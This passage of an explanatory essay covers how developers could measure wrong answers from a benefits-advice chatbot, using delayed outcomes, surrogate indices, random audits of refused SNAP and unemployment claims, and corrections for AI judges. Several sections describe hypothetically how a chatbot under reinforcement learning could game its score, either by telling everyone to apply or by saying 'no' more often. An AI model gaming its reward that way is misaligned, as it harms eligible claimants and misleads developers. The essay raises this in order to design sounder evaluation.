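A developer who can't accurately simulate the consequences of an answer could wait to see what actually happens. A *delayed outcome signal* is evidence of what later happened to someone, such as an award, a refusal or a lapsed claim. Unlike a rating, it needn't depend on what the person believes. The mother in Texas may have been happy to hear that she qualified, but the agency still refuses her claim. The table compares four signals a developer could collect.

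| Signal | Errors it can reveal | When | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message | Any error the person has discovered | Whenever the developer asks | People who reply |
| Award or refusal letter | Mostly a wrong yes | About 30 days after a SNAP claim, sometimes longer | People who claimed |
| Payment that doesn't arrive | A missed deadline or unreported change | Up to a year after the advice, often at a renewal | People already receiving the benefit |
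| Match with benefit records | A wrong no | Whenever the agency compares its records | People whose income and savings are already on file |

The developer could follow up with the mother in Ohio by asking whether she applied, instead of asking for another rating. She would answer that she didn't, because the chatbot told her she had too much money. The developer would then know that nobody had tested the chatbot's answer.

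A match with SNAP records alone wouldn't help much, because it would show only that neither she nor the mother in Texas receives SNAP. To tell them apart, someone would also need to know each woman's income, savings and state.

### A deposit that doesn't arrive

More than 5 million people a month check their SNAP balance with an app made by Propel. According to Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*, about 200,000 of them have a break in their payments. The usual cause is paperwork, such as the report that most recipients file about six months after applying, or the yearly renewal. Propel wrote a program that detects when an expected deposit is missing and alerts the user.

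Some people react by applying again from scratch, which starts a new 30-day wait, though a smaller step is often enough. In California, someone who missed the deadline for the six-month report can file it up to a month late and still get benefits back. Propel tested two tools that help people find the right step, a form for about 1,300 Californians and an AI chatbot for about 1,000 people nationwide. Compared with randomly chosen control groups, users of each tool got their next deposit sooner and were more likely to have their benefits restored in the same month. Propel describes the gains as modest and gives no figures.

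Most people who used the chatbot didn't rate it, and few of those who did were unhappy. The deposit records cover every user and can expose errors that users wouldn't notice. If a chatbot tells a Californian to reapply when she could have sent in a late report, she may be grateful when the money returns. But the deposit dates would show that people who get this advice wait longer.

Propel used the deposits to test its tools, but a developer could also use them to train a model by rewarding advice that shortens the wait. The method works only for people who were expecting a payment. The mother in Ohio has never received SNAP, so there is no missing deposit to detect.

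### Late outcomes and missing ones

Even when the harm does come to light, a developer has to decide how long to wait for it. Suppose it surfaces after 90 days on average and the delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that an error still hidden has the same chance of surfacing on any given day. The share that has surfaced after *t* days is then

$$1 - e^{-t/90}$$

That gives 14% after 14 days, 63% after 90 days and 98% after a year. A developer who checked after 14 days and counted everything else as correct would mistake 86% of these errors for good answers.

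Advertisers have a similar problem, because someone who clicks on an advert may not buy anything until weeks later. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, dealt with it by modelling both the probability *p* that a click ever leads to a sale and the time the sale takes. If there has been no sale after *t* days, either none is coming or it is still on its way. With an average delay of 90 days, the probability of having seen nothing yet is

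$$(1-p) + p\,e^{-t/90}$$

The model fits *p* and the average delay to the sales and silences so far. Silence is weak evidence at first that no sale is coming, but it becomes strong evidence as time passes. Applied to chatbot errors, the same method could estimate from 14 errors found after 14 days that the total will eventually reach about 97.

Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) point out in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* that real delays often don't follow an exponential distribution. Their model learns the pattern of delays from the data, and it predicted sales better than the exponential model. This could help with benefits, where many errors probably surface together at renewals.

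Neither version can correct for errors that are never discovered. The models sort clicks into those that will lead to a sale and those that won't. This works for an advertiser, because a customer who never buys is a lost sale. But if the models predict complaints instead of sales, they group undiscovered errors with correct answers, because neither leads to a complaint.

In the earlier example, a chatbot wrongly told 200 people that they didn't qualify, and only 4 of them found out. With enough data, the model could correctly predict that there will be 4 complaints, but it can't work out from those complaints that 200 people got a wrong answer.

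Waiting longer can even make the model's estimate worse. Suppose the developer assumes that 20% of "no" answers are wrong and that all the wrong ones surface eventually, after 90 days on average. If no error has surfaced two weeks after the mother in Ohio gets her answer, the model gives about an 18% chance that the answer was wrong. If none has surfaced after a year, that estimate falls to 0.4%.

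### Finding people who never claimed

Governments can sometimes tell from their records that someone is entitled to a benefit she has never claimed. In Britain, pensioners who claim Housing Benefit, which helps with rent, give their local council details of their income and savings. *Pension Credit 'Invitation to Claim' Trial* (Yates, Gifford and colleagues, 2024) compared these details with the Department for Work and Pensions' records of who receives Pension Credit, and found about 144,500 pensioner households that seemed to be entitled to it but weren't getting it.

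In July 2023 the department wrote to the 2,409 of these households that lived in ten council areas and invited them to claim. The other 142,000 or so got no letter and served as a control group. The researchers then counted claims over almost four months.

They also found that about two-thirds of the households they had written to weren't entitled at the time. Among other mistakes, the original match had left out some people's state pensions and their partners' pensions. Correcting the criteria left 708 households on the list.

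| | Households that claimed | Claims that succeeded | Households that got an award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list, letter | 29.6% | 37.4% | 11.1% |
| Original list, no letter | 3.8% | 61.7% | 2.3% |
| Refined list, letter | 36.6% | 75.3% | 27.5% |
| Refined list, no letter | 6.2% | 75.0% | 4.6% |

Of the 2,409 households that got a letter, 267 went on to get an award, worth £46 a week on average, without anyone having to complain. Many of the 19 people the researchers interviewed had assumed they wouldn't qualify, including some who turned out to be entitled. Some had been ineligible when they applied years earlier and thought they still were. Correctly telling someone that they don't qualify can therefore become wrong when circumstances change, and a person who still believes it has no reason to ask again.

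Data matching misses many people, though, because only about one in six pensioners who go without Pension Credit receives Housing Benefit. Even on the refined list, 63% of the households that got a letter didn't claim, so they are probably entitled, but this hasn't been confirmed.

A campaign backed by the Mayor of London had a similar yield. Policy in Practice's *How data made London's pensioners better off* reports that 8,200 letters led 2,165 people to claim an average of £3,879 each, or just under £8.4 million in total. Policy in Practice sells this kind of service, and some of the people who claimed would probably have done so anyway.

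The British government has also tried paying people before they claim. In a trial that began in November 2010, it used its records to estimate how much Pension Credit some pensioners were missing and paid it to them for a short time. According to the Department for Work and Pensions, 9% of them had successfully claimed by the following August, compared with just over 3% of similar pensioners outside the trial. The department's *Mass means testing has failed pensioners* mentions that some recipients still thought they weren't eligible after the money had arrived. A follow-up message from a chatbot may not convince such people either.

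The department now routinely matches data. Since February 2026, it has invited all new Housing Benefit claimants who may be eligible for Pension Credit to apply, a minister said in UK Parliament's *Pension Credit* (2026).

If a chatbot tells a pensioner that she doesn't qualify, and she later gets a letter like this and is given an award, the developer has good reason to suspect that the chatbot was wrong. But her circumstances may have changed since the conversation. In the 2023 trial, 72 of the 267 households whose claims succeeded had become entitled only after the department wrote to them. A developer who treated every later award as proof of an earlier mistake would penalise some correct answers.

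### Predicting awards from early signs

Waiting for awards slows training down, so a developer might prefer to learn from steps that people take sooner, such as starting an application. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a way to do this for research on job training, where the results can take years to appear. They combine several early outcomes into a *surrogate index*, which is the long-term outcome one would predict from them. For SNAP it would be

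$$\text{surrogate index} = \mathbb{E}[\text{award} \mid \text{early signs, background}]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average among past users with the same early signs and the same background. In a Californian job training experiment, employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years. The estimate was also more precise than one based on the full nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller.

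Suppose past records show that 60% of people who start a SNAP application get an award, and that nobody gets one without starting an application. A developer randomly assigns 1,000 users to an old chatbot and 1,000 to a new one. Two weeks later, 100 users of the old chatbot and 150 of the new one have started an application. The index predicts 60 awards for the old chatbot and 90 for the new one, long before the agency has decided most of the claims.

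The prediction is right only if the chatbot affects awards entirely through the early signs. Two people with the same background who have both started an application must have the same chance of an award, whichever chatbot they used. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two other conditions. The choice of chatbot must be random, at least among people with the same background, and early signs must predict awards as well in the new test as they did in the past records.

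Spotify has used a similar idea to recommend podcasts. Its old system chose the show a user was most likely to try. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a system that multiplies this probability by the number of days the user is predicted to listen to the show over about two months if she tries it. In a randomised test, fewer people tried the recommended show, but they spent 81% more minutes on it over 60 days and listened on 32% more days. These figures exclude users for whom the old and new systems would have picked the same show. In a larger test, the new system raised total podcast listening in the eighth week by 1.7%.

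The method assumes that someone who tries a show because Spotify recommended it will come back as often as someone who found it another way. The researchers checked this, and their predictions closely matched how much people later listened.

However, the prediction for each show used data from people who had first tried it at least 60 days earlier, so the system had little information about new releases. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) updated the predictions as each day's listening came in. For recently released shows, this increased the number of days people listened over the following 60 days, measured per recommendation shown, by more than 50%. In simulations, a program that relied only on whether listeners came back the next day did poorly.

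A benefits developer could update its predictions in the same way each time a user starts the form, sends in documents or attends an interview. But the mother in Ohio takes none of these steps, so the index correctly predicts that she won't get an award. It doesn't show that she could have received one.

### Applications instead of awards

Training a chatbot to increase applications can stop applications from predicting awards, because the easiest way to get more applications is to tell everyone to apply. In the SNAP example, suppose the new chatbot got its extra 50 applications by telling people like the mother in Texas that they qualified. The index still predicts 90 awards, but there are only 60, and another 50 people have filled in the forms for nothing.

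Something similar happened with the Pension Credit letters. In the control group, 61.7% of claims succeeded. Applying that rate to the 713 claims from households that got a letter predicts 440 awards, but there were only 267. For the refined list, the same method predicts 194 awards, and there were 195. So claims were a good guide to awards only when the department wrote to the right people. The control group wasn't random, but the contrast is hard to explain in any other way, since the researchers know that most of the original letters went to people who weren't entitled.

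Training a chatbot on applications would push it to get as many claims as possible, which wasn't even the department's goal. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, one of whom raised the problem of "metric gaming". A company might notice that people who are active after 7 days are often still active after 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, more people will be active on day 7, but they may not stay any longer.

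Early signs can also be misleading without any gaming. People who are good with paperwork are more likely to start an application and to finish it, so past records exaggerate how much starting one helps. If a chatbot persuades less organised people to start, fewer of them will get an award than the index predicts. In the worst case, the early signs improve while the long-term outcome gets worse, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the surrogate paradox.

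Most of the experts at the workshop consider such reversals rare. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week results would have led to the same decision as the two-month results 95% of the time. But the exceptions include changes to the quality of what people see. When Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. A chatbot that raises false hopes may have effects more like those of Facebook's change than those of a typical Netflix test.

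Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. For a benefits chatbot, that would mean regularly comparing predicted awards with real ones and rebuilding the index when they diverge. The developer should also penalize the chatbot for failed claims, because otherwise it will still score best by telling everyone to apply.

### What else affects the outcome

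Even a real award or refusal is a noisy way to judge an answer. A chatbot may correctly tell someone to apply, but the office may then lose her payslip and refuse the claim. She may also miss the interview, or the rules may change while she waits. The number of people on SNAP fell by about 10% in a year, so a chatbot judged by its users' awards could have seemed to get worse over that period even if its answers hadn't changed.

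The solution is a comparison group. If a developer randomly assigns users to two versions of a chatbot in the same weeks, both groups deal with the same offices and the same rules. Without its control group, the British department might have credited its letters with all 267 awards. Yates and colleagues estimated that the letters led to 211 of them, after allowing for people who would have claimed anyway. This estimate is uncertain because they chose the ten areas to represent different parts of the country rather than at random.

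They also had to decide when to stop counting. Some claims were still undecided after four months, so a longer period would have included more awards. But it would also have included more claims unrelated to the letters, such as those from people who had seen an advertising campaign.

Comparisons like this need many users. Suppose 10% of people using one version of a chatbot get an award and 12% of those using another version do. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need about 3,800 users of each version. If users rarely ask about any one rule, such as Ohio's savings limit, finding enough who do could take years.

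Even a clear result shows only which version is better overall, not which of its thousands of answers to correct. The developer could instead reward each answer according to what happened to the person who received it. But a wrong "no" would then receive the same reward as a correct one, and the developer could discover the error only from similar people who applied anyway.

### Linking conversations to records

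A developer needs to know who someone is to find out whether they got an award. Yates and colleagues tracked people by National Insurance number but still missed failed claims made by a partner. They worked inside the department that pays Pension Credit and got the Housing Benefit data through an agreement with local councils. Councils that want to reuse the department's data to find people who are missing out on benefits must first notify the department and meet legal requirements, according to the minister's answer in the UK Parliament. A private company that runs a chatbot would need its own agreement with each agency, which in the United States could mean one for every state.

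Conversations can also be more revealing than benefit records. Someone may ask a chatbot about cash work she hasn't reported, or about a partner who stays most nights, because she doesn't dare ask the benefits office. If the office could read the conversation, her question might lead to an investigation. People who worry about this may stop asking, or leave out facts the answer depends on.

Developers should therefore ask for permission before linking any records, but the people who agree may not be typical. Those with the most to fear from the benefits office are probably the most likely to refuse. Asking for consent also slows the comparison. If only one in ten users agrees, developers have to ask 38,000 people for each version to get the 3,800 the test needs.

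In the 2010 trial, the Department for Work and Pensions found that participants were generally happy for the government to use their data to pay them a benefit. That is encouraging for using records to send letters and make automatic payments. But the participants got money in return, and nobody asked them whether a company could use their private conversations to train a chatbot.

Some designs reveal much less. A developer could give the agency a list of consenting users and the version each one used, and the agency could send back only the number of awards for each version, so the developer wouldn't learn who got one. The agency wouldn't see any conversations. The developer could use these counts to choose between two versions, but not to train on individual answers.

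Agency records offer another option, which doesn't involve chatbot users. When data matching leads someone to a benefit she had been missing, the agency has a real case with a known answer. It could remove her name and other identifying details, and the developer could then ask the chatbot whether a person in those circumstances qualifies. If the chatbot answers no, the developer has found a wrong answer without needing a user to discover it. However, these cases come only from people who were already in the agency's records and who answered its letter, so the developer would learn little from them about someone like the mother in Ohio, who may not be in any agency's files.

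## What do random checks of refusals find?

An expert can check a refusal without waiting for a complaint or a later outcome to reveal a mistake. If the refusals are chosen at random, those that nobody challenged are as likely to be checked as those that people appealed. American benefit agencies already check random samples of refusals, and Britain runs similar random checks on people who are receiving a benefit.

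### Refused unemployment claims

Each US state runs unemployment insurance, which pays people for a time after they lose a job. The federal Department of Labor requires states to check random samples of both the payments they make and the claims they refuse. The checks on refusals are called Denied Claims Accuracy. According to the department's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, each state draws a separate sample of each of three kinds of refusal every week and checks at least 150 of each kind a year. The table gives the national results for July 2022 to June 2023.

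| Kind of refusal | Typical reason | Refusals | Cases checked | Share that were wrong | Wrong and not yet corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | Earned too little before losing the job | 1.43 million | 7,469 | 11.26% ± 0.78 | 9.58% |
| Separation | Quit, or lost the job for misconduct | 1.41 million | 7,719 | 11.05% ± 0.65 | 9.36% |
| Nonseparation | Not looking for work, or didn't report income | 3.30 million | 7,726 | 12.94% ± 0.69 | 10.79% |

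The investigators reread the file and try to contact the claimant and the employer, and sometimes a doctor, school or union. Suppose a state refuses benefits to a warehouse worker because his employer reported that he quit. The investigator asks the worker why, learns that he had hurt his back, and confirms this with his doctor. If the state's law accepts that as a good reason to leave, the refusal was wrong, even though the caseworker had judged the original file correctly. For monetary refusals, the state waits two weeks before drawing the sample, so that wage records from other states have time to arrive.

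Investigators check only the issue that led to the refusal. If the state wrongly judged someone unavailable for work, that person might also have earned too little to qualify. Some of the people counted in these percentages would therefore have received nothing anyway.

Applying these rates to all 6.1 million refusals gives about 743,000 wrong ones. Probably fewer people were affected, since one person can be refused several times. The agency or an appeal had corrected about 16% of the wrong refusals by the time the investigators finished, which in most states took less than 90 days for nearly all cases. The rest were still uncorrected, even though the people refused had a formal decision against them and a right to appeal. Later appeals will have corrected more of them.

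In *Workers Denied*, a review for a workers' advocacy group, O'Rourke (2025) found that the national rates had mostly stayed between 10% and 15% since 2011. The 2023 results were the latest available at the time.

States differ far more than the national rates suggest. Connecticut was wrong in 51% of its monetary refusals, give or take 10 percentage points, and Indiana in 1.4%, give or take 2. Georgia was wrong in 35% of its monetary refusals but in fewer than 1% of its nonseparation refusals. O'Rourke reports that incorrect wages accounted for 98% of the errors in Georgia's monetary refusals. Because Georgia issues many more refusals of the other two kinds, a single combined rate would have been under 5%, and the problem with wage records would have been easy to miss.

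In California, investigators found some fault in 97% of monetary refusals, but only 26% of the refusals were wrong. Most of the other faults concerned a second calculation of earnings that state law requires. For a claim made in May 2026, the usual calculation counts earnings from January to December 2025, while the alternative counts the latest four completed quarters, April 2025 to March 2026. Someone who started work in autumn 2025 may qualify only under the alternative. Across the states that offer it, only 39% of people refused for low earnings got a decision under the alternative. The chatbot made a similar mistake when it applied the federal savings limit to the mother in Ohio without checking whether her state had waived it.

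### Why the headline rate leaves them out

The Labor Department's best-known measure of accuracy is the improper payment rate. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* gives the 2025 figures as 12.65% overpaid, or about $4.6 billion, and 0.50% underpaid, or $179 million. Neither figure includes wrong refusals, because the department's *UI Payment Integrity* defines an improper payment as one that the agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, and a refusal isn't a payment. If a state pays someone $300 a week when she is due $350, the missing $50 counts as an underpayment, but wrongly refusing her the whole $350 adds nothing to the rate.

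The department doesn't estimate what wrong refusals cost claimants. O'Rourke cites a 1998 pilot study which suggested that the loss could exceed 3% of all regular state benefits paid. At that rate, claimants would have lost more than $1 billion in 2025, about six times the official underpayments. The pilot is far too old to rely on for this figure, but it suggests that the official 0.50% is a poor guide to how much eligible people miss out on. The department aims to cut the improper payment rate to 9.9% in fiscal year 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Improper Payments Historical Information*, and a state could help meet that goal without correcting any wrong refusals.

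### Refused and cancelled food benefits

SNAP has a similar system. Every month, each state reviews a random sample of households whose benefits it denied, suspended or ended, and federal reviewers recheck some of these cases. These reviews produce the *case and procedural error rate*, which was 43.81% for fiscal year 2024, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). State rates ranged from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia. For October 2025 to February 2026, the states' own figures, before the federal recheck, come to about 36%, according to the North Carolina health department's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026).

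The 44% rate includes failures to follow federal procedure, so it doesn't mean that 44% of these households were entitled to SNAP. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's rate as covering refusals that were improper or came without adequate notice. Suppose the mother in Texas applies and the state correctly refuses her, but its letter doesn't properly explain why. Her case would count as an error, and so would the Ohio mother's if Ohio refused her because of a savings limit it doesn't have. The share of cases with any fault can be much higher than the share with the wrong result. In California's unemployment figures, the two shares were 97% and 26%.

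Procedural faults still make wrong refusals harder to find. A woman whose letter doesn't explain the refusal can't tell whether it was wrong, so she has less reason to appeal. But a developer who trained a chatbot to avoid these faults might improve the wording of its refusals without reducing the number that are wrong.

The financial penalties for states depend on a different measure, the *payment error rate*. It adds together the overpayments and underpayments to households that receive SNAP, as a share of all benefits paid. According to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025), a state becomes liable when its rate is very probably more than 5% above the national rate for two years running. The amount is

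$$\text{penalty} = 10\% \times (\text{payment error rate} - 6\%) \times \text{benefits paid}$$

Pennsylvania paid out $3.72 billion in 2023 with an error rate of 16.61%, so its liability was about $39.5 million. Seven states, counting the District of Columbia, owed a total of $102 million. Georgia owed nothing, although reviewers found fault with 82% of its refusals and terminations that year.

The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) explains that from fiscal year 2028 states must pay a share that depends on their payment error rate. A state with a rate of at least 6% but below 8% will pay 5%, or $50 million if it issues $1 billion a year, while a state just under 6% will pay nothing. USDA (2026) announced a national rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, so most states have a strong reason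 to lower their rates, but wrong refusals don't affect how much they pay.

### British claimants who could get more

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions also takes random samples, but only of people it is already paying. Its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) describes how a reviewer compares the claimant's records in different government systems, then interviews her, usually by phone, using a detailed set of questions about her circumstances. If her rent has gone up or her health has got worse since she last told the department, she may be able to get more money.

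The department calls this extra money *unfulfilled eligibility*. DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) estimates it at 1.2% of benefit spending, or £3.7 billion, for the year ending March 2026. The year before, it was 1.3%, also £3.7 billion, and the change could be due to chance. The rate varies widely between benefits. It rounds to zero for the state pension but is 8.5% for Disability Living Allowance, which now mostly accepts new claims only for children. Of every 100 Disability Living Allowance claims, 20 are affected, and in all of those the person needed more help than the department knew about.

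Until a few years ago, the department counted these sums as underpayments caused by claimants' mistakes. It reclassified them because, in law, people aren't eligible for an increase until they report the change that would lead to it. The reclassification makes sense legally, but a mother still loses the money if a chatbot tells her she needn't report that her disabled son's condition has got worse.

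The department draws the sample from a list of payments, so it excludes people who never claimed and people whom the department refused. It also excludes claimants with an award of zero, who make up about 8% of Universal Credit claims. Reviewers dropped another 483 cases from the sample because the benefit had stopped or was suspended before the review. Most of those decisions were probably right, but if the department had wrongly ended someone's benefit, the review would not have checked that decision.

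### What a chatbot developer could copy

None of these systems would find the mother in Ohio, because she never applied. But the chatbot's developer may have a record that no agency has, of the conversation in which the chatbot told her no. By sampling such conversations at random, the developer can check on people who never made a claim, and the mother's polite conversation is as likely to be picked as one that ended in a complaint.

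The developer should also sample negative answers separately. Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 benefits questions a month and says no in 5,000 of them, and 12% of those negative answers are wrong. A random sample of 400 answers would contain about 20 negative answers, two or three of them wrong. A sample of 400 negative answers would contain about 48 wrong ones, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points. Georgia's results are a reason to divide the negative answers into types, such as "you don't qualify" and "you don't need to report that". A program would have to sort the answers and would miss some negative ones, so experts should also check a smaller sample of the other answers.

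Rebuilding the facts is the hardest part to copy. An expert who reads only the mother's conversation doesn't know her state, but can see that the chatbot had no basis for saying no and mark the answer wrong for that reason. To find out whether the wrong answer cost her anything, someone has to ask her where she lives, what she earns and who lives with her. If she agreed to be contacted, the expert could also tell her to apply. The Labor Department has states correct the wrong refusals they find, where the law allows it.

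Many people won't reply to a check. Unemployment investigators didn't interview the claimant in 57% of monetary refusals, 49% of separation refusals and 43% of nonseparation refusals. They still completed about 97% of the cases because they could use agency records and ask employers, which a chatbot developer usually can't do. People who don't reply may also differ from those who do. In the checks on payments, investigators found errors in 14% of cases where the claimant answered the questionnaire and 25% where the claimant didn't, although failing to answer can itself affect eligibility. A developer should therefore report how many users it couldn't reach instead of assuming that they resemble the rest.

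### Are the checks reliable enough, and worth the cost?

With 150 cases and an error rate of about 11%, the margin of error is roughly 5 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish Connecticut from Indiana, but not to show whether a state has improved from 12% to 10%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Very small samples can mislead people who take the results at face value. Delaware completed checks on only 25 of the 465 refusals it had drawn, and its official error rate for all three kinds is 0%, with a margin of error of zero, because the usual formula gives a zero margin whenever a sample contains no errors. Delaware found no errors in the nine monetary refusals it checked, but the true rate could still plausibly be above 25%.

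Reviewers also disagree. Idaho's own reviewers put its SNAP case and procedural error rate for 2023 at 6.77%, but the federal recheck raised it to 16.50%. New York's rose from 38% to 47%. The recheck raised the rate in 39 of 53 states and territories and lowered it in only four. A second reviewer may notice things the first one missed, but state reviewers may also be too easy on their own agency. The national rate barely moved, from 43.06% to 44.52%, so disagreement matters much less nationally than for a single state. A developer could copy the recheck by giving some of the cases to outside experts.

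People sometimes disagree about what should count as a mistake. The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* criticizes SNAP reviews because they can count an error against a state even when the caseworker made the right decision at the time. A chatbot's answer could likewise be counted as an error because a user left out her second job. Auditors could record separately whether the answer was wrong for her and whether the chatbot could have got it right by asking another question. Training could be expected to fix only the errors that another question would have prevented.

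Cost is a stronger objection, because careful checks take people and time. In 1991, the Labor Department tested phone calls as a replacement for in-person interviews in its checks on payments. Phone checks cost about half as much, but in three of the four states they found only 60% as much overpaid money as in-person checks did. Checks on refusals are cheaper than checks on payments because they cover a single issue and collect at most a third of the information. The sample can also be a tiny share of all cases. The unemployment investigators checked about one refusal in 270, and the British reviewers checked about one claim in 2,000.

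Ho and colleagues argue that public agencies have no real alternative to evaluating their AI systems. American courts have traditionally protected people's right to a fair decision, known as *due process*, by hearing individual cases, but a few plaintiffs can't keep watch over millions of decisions. They conclude that an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it probably violates due process. Their own audit of chatbots run by state agencies exposed weaknesses in systems that almost nobody had examined. They also point out that such evaluation is feasible, since the US tax agency has long evaluated its telephone help lines, which do much the same job as a chatbot. This practical argument also applies to a private company whose chatbot answers the same questions, although the constitutional argument applies directly only to governments.

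### Do agencies fix only the errors they pay for?

SNAP's penalties seem to give states a reason to refuse doubtful claims. Suppose an applicant very probably qualifies, but one document is missing. Paying her may raise the state's payment error rate if reviewers later object, but refusing her leaves that rate unchanged. *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*, from the US think tank CBPP, explains that since 2022 some procedural errors have made the whole benefit count as an overpayment, even when the household was eligible and got the right amount.

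Iowa looks like an example of this. Its payment error rate fell from 12.5% in 2019 to 5.2% in 2023, while its error rate for refusals and terminations rose from 19% to 33%, and then to 46% in 2024. Iowa HHS's *Iowa's SNAP error rate below 6%, protecting taxpayer dollars* (2026) credits the low payment error rate to clearer policies, better staff training and improved case reviews, and says the state will avoid federal penalties in 2028. The state evidently worked hard on the payment error rate, which can cost it money. It is much less certain whether that work made its refusals worse, because the error rate for refusals and terminations also counts procedural mistakes.

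But Maryland, one of the seven states that owed money for 2023, reduced both kinds of error. Its payment error rate fell from 36% to 19% in a year, while its error rate for refusals and terminations fell from 55% to 44%, then to 27% the year after. The seven states with payment error rates below 6% in 2023 had an average error rate of 22% for refusals and terminations, compared with 58% for the seven that owed money. Well-run agencies seem to do better at both. These figures don't show that states generally give in to the temptation the penalties create. A proper test would compare similar states with and without penalties.

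A chatbot may be more likely than a caseworker to give in to pressure to say "no". A caseworker has professional standards and may feel sorry for the applicant, while reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever raises its score. If a developer's audit penalised only wrong "yes" answers, the easiest way to improve the score would be to answer "no" more often. The developer therefore has to penalise wrong "no" answers as well.

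Measuring errors without penalizing them doesn't seem to be enough either. Unemployment agencies have had national figures on wrong refusals for well over a decade, but the rates have not fallen for long. The investigators' samples contained roughly 2,700 wrong refusals in the year to June 2023, out of an estimated 743,000 nationwide. Correcting those 2,700 helps the people whose cases were randomly sampled, but it does nothing for the others unless the agency also changes whatever caused the mistakes.

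## How could a few checked answers correct the training?

A chatbot developer can get more out of a random audit than a benefits agency can, because one model answers everyone who asks. If a few hundred checked answers could improve that model, they would also help people whose conversations no expert had read.

Suppose a chatbot tells 100,000 people that they don't qualify for a benefit, and experts check 400 of these answers, chosen at random. If they find 40 wrong, the error rate for all the answers is about 10%, give or take 2.9 percentage points. So about 10,000 people were wrongly told they didn't qualify, and the true number is probably between 7,100 and 12,900. If 2% of the 10,000 discovered the error and complained, the developer would have heard from 200 people.

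The sample works because the developer knows how likely each answer was to get into it. Every answer had a 1 in 250 chance, so each one that the experts check stands for 250, and 40 wrong answers stand for 10,000. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*, because the weight is one divided by the probability of selection:

$$\text{estimated wrong answers} = \sum_{\text{wrong answers found}} \frac{1}{\text{probability of selection}}$$

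The weights matter more when some answers are more likely to be checked than others. Say the developer is most worried about people with no income, who got 20,000 of the 100,000 noes. The experts check 200 of those and 200 of the other 80,000, and find 30 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. Each error in the first group stands for 100 and each in the second for 400, so the estimate is 3,000 + 4,000, or 7,000 errors. Without weights, 40 errors in 400 checks would suggest an error rate of 10%, or 10,000 errors. That is too high because people with no income got half of the checked answers but only a fifth of all the noes.

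Nobody knows the right weights for complaints or copied answers. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* estimates them from the data, and its proof that the result is unbiased holds only if those estimates are right. If the developer instead uses a lottery to choose which answers to check, it sets the probabilities itself and doesn't have to estimate them.

### Letting an AI judge mark the rest

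Expert checks are slow, so the developer might also ask an AI judge to mark all 100,000 answers. Suppose it marks 6% as wrong. On the 400 answers that the experts checked, it also marks 6% as wrong, or 24 answers, where the experts found 40. The judge's rate is therefore about four points too low, and the developer adds the four points back:

$$\underbrace{6\%}_{\text{judge, all answers}} + \underbrace{(10\% - 6\%)}_{\text{experts minus judge, checked answers}} = 10\%$$

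*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents this method for any situation with a few trusted measurements and many easily made predictions. Here it gives the same 10% that the experts reached without the judge. The judge helps when the sample, by chance, has an unusual share of wrong answers. If 44 of the 400 were wrong, the experts alone would estimate a rate of 11%. But the judge would probably flag more of the sample too, say 7%, compared with 6% of all answers. The corrected estimate would then be 6% + (11% − 7%), which is 10% again.

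The margin of error on the corrected estimate is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{gap}}}{400} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{100{,}000}}$$

where σ²_gap measures how much the difference between judge and expert varies from answer to answer, and σ²_judge how much the judge's own marks vary. The judge's term is tiny because it is divided by 100,000. So the judge narrows the margin when its disagreements with the experts vary less than the experts' verdicts do. In this example, that takes at least 14 correct flags out of 24.

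| Judge's 24 flags that the experts confirm | Margin with the plain correction | Margin with a tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| 18 | ±2.6 points | ±2.5 points |
| 12 | ±3.1 points | ±2.8 points |

The experts' margin without a judge is ±2.9 points. If all 24 flags are right, 400 checks with the judge give the same precision as about 930 without it. If only half are right, the plain correction makes the estimate slightly less precise than using the experts' checks alone. The tuned version comes from *PPI++* (2023), which multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight that depends on how well the judge agrees with the experts. With 12 correct flags the weight is about 0.43, and for a judge that flags answers at random it would be close to zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 checked answers for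 tuning.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested such corrections in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using real votes from people who chose between answers from Claude Opus 4 and one of three other models. Two AI judges marked the same comparisons. The researchers treated only a random 10% of the human votes as known, and repeated this with 1,000 different draws. In three of the six pairings of judge and model, the judge's uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true result. The tuned correction's interval contained it about 90% of the time in every pairing.

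Those intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average. By the usual formula, the 40 to 50 human votes alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. The correction therefore removed the judges' bias but apparently added no precision. The judges were poor, some barely better than guessing. A developer with a judge like that gains little from its 100,000 marks and would do better to pay for more expert checks.

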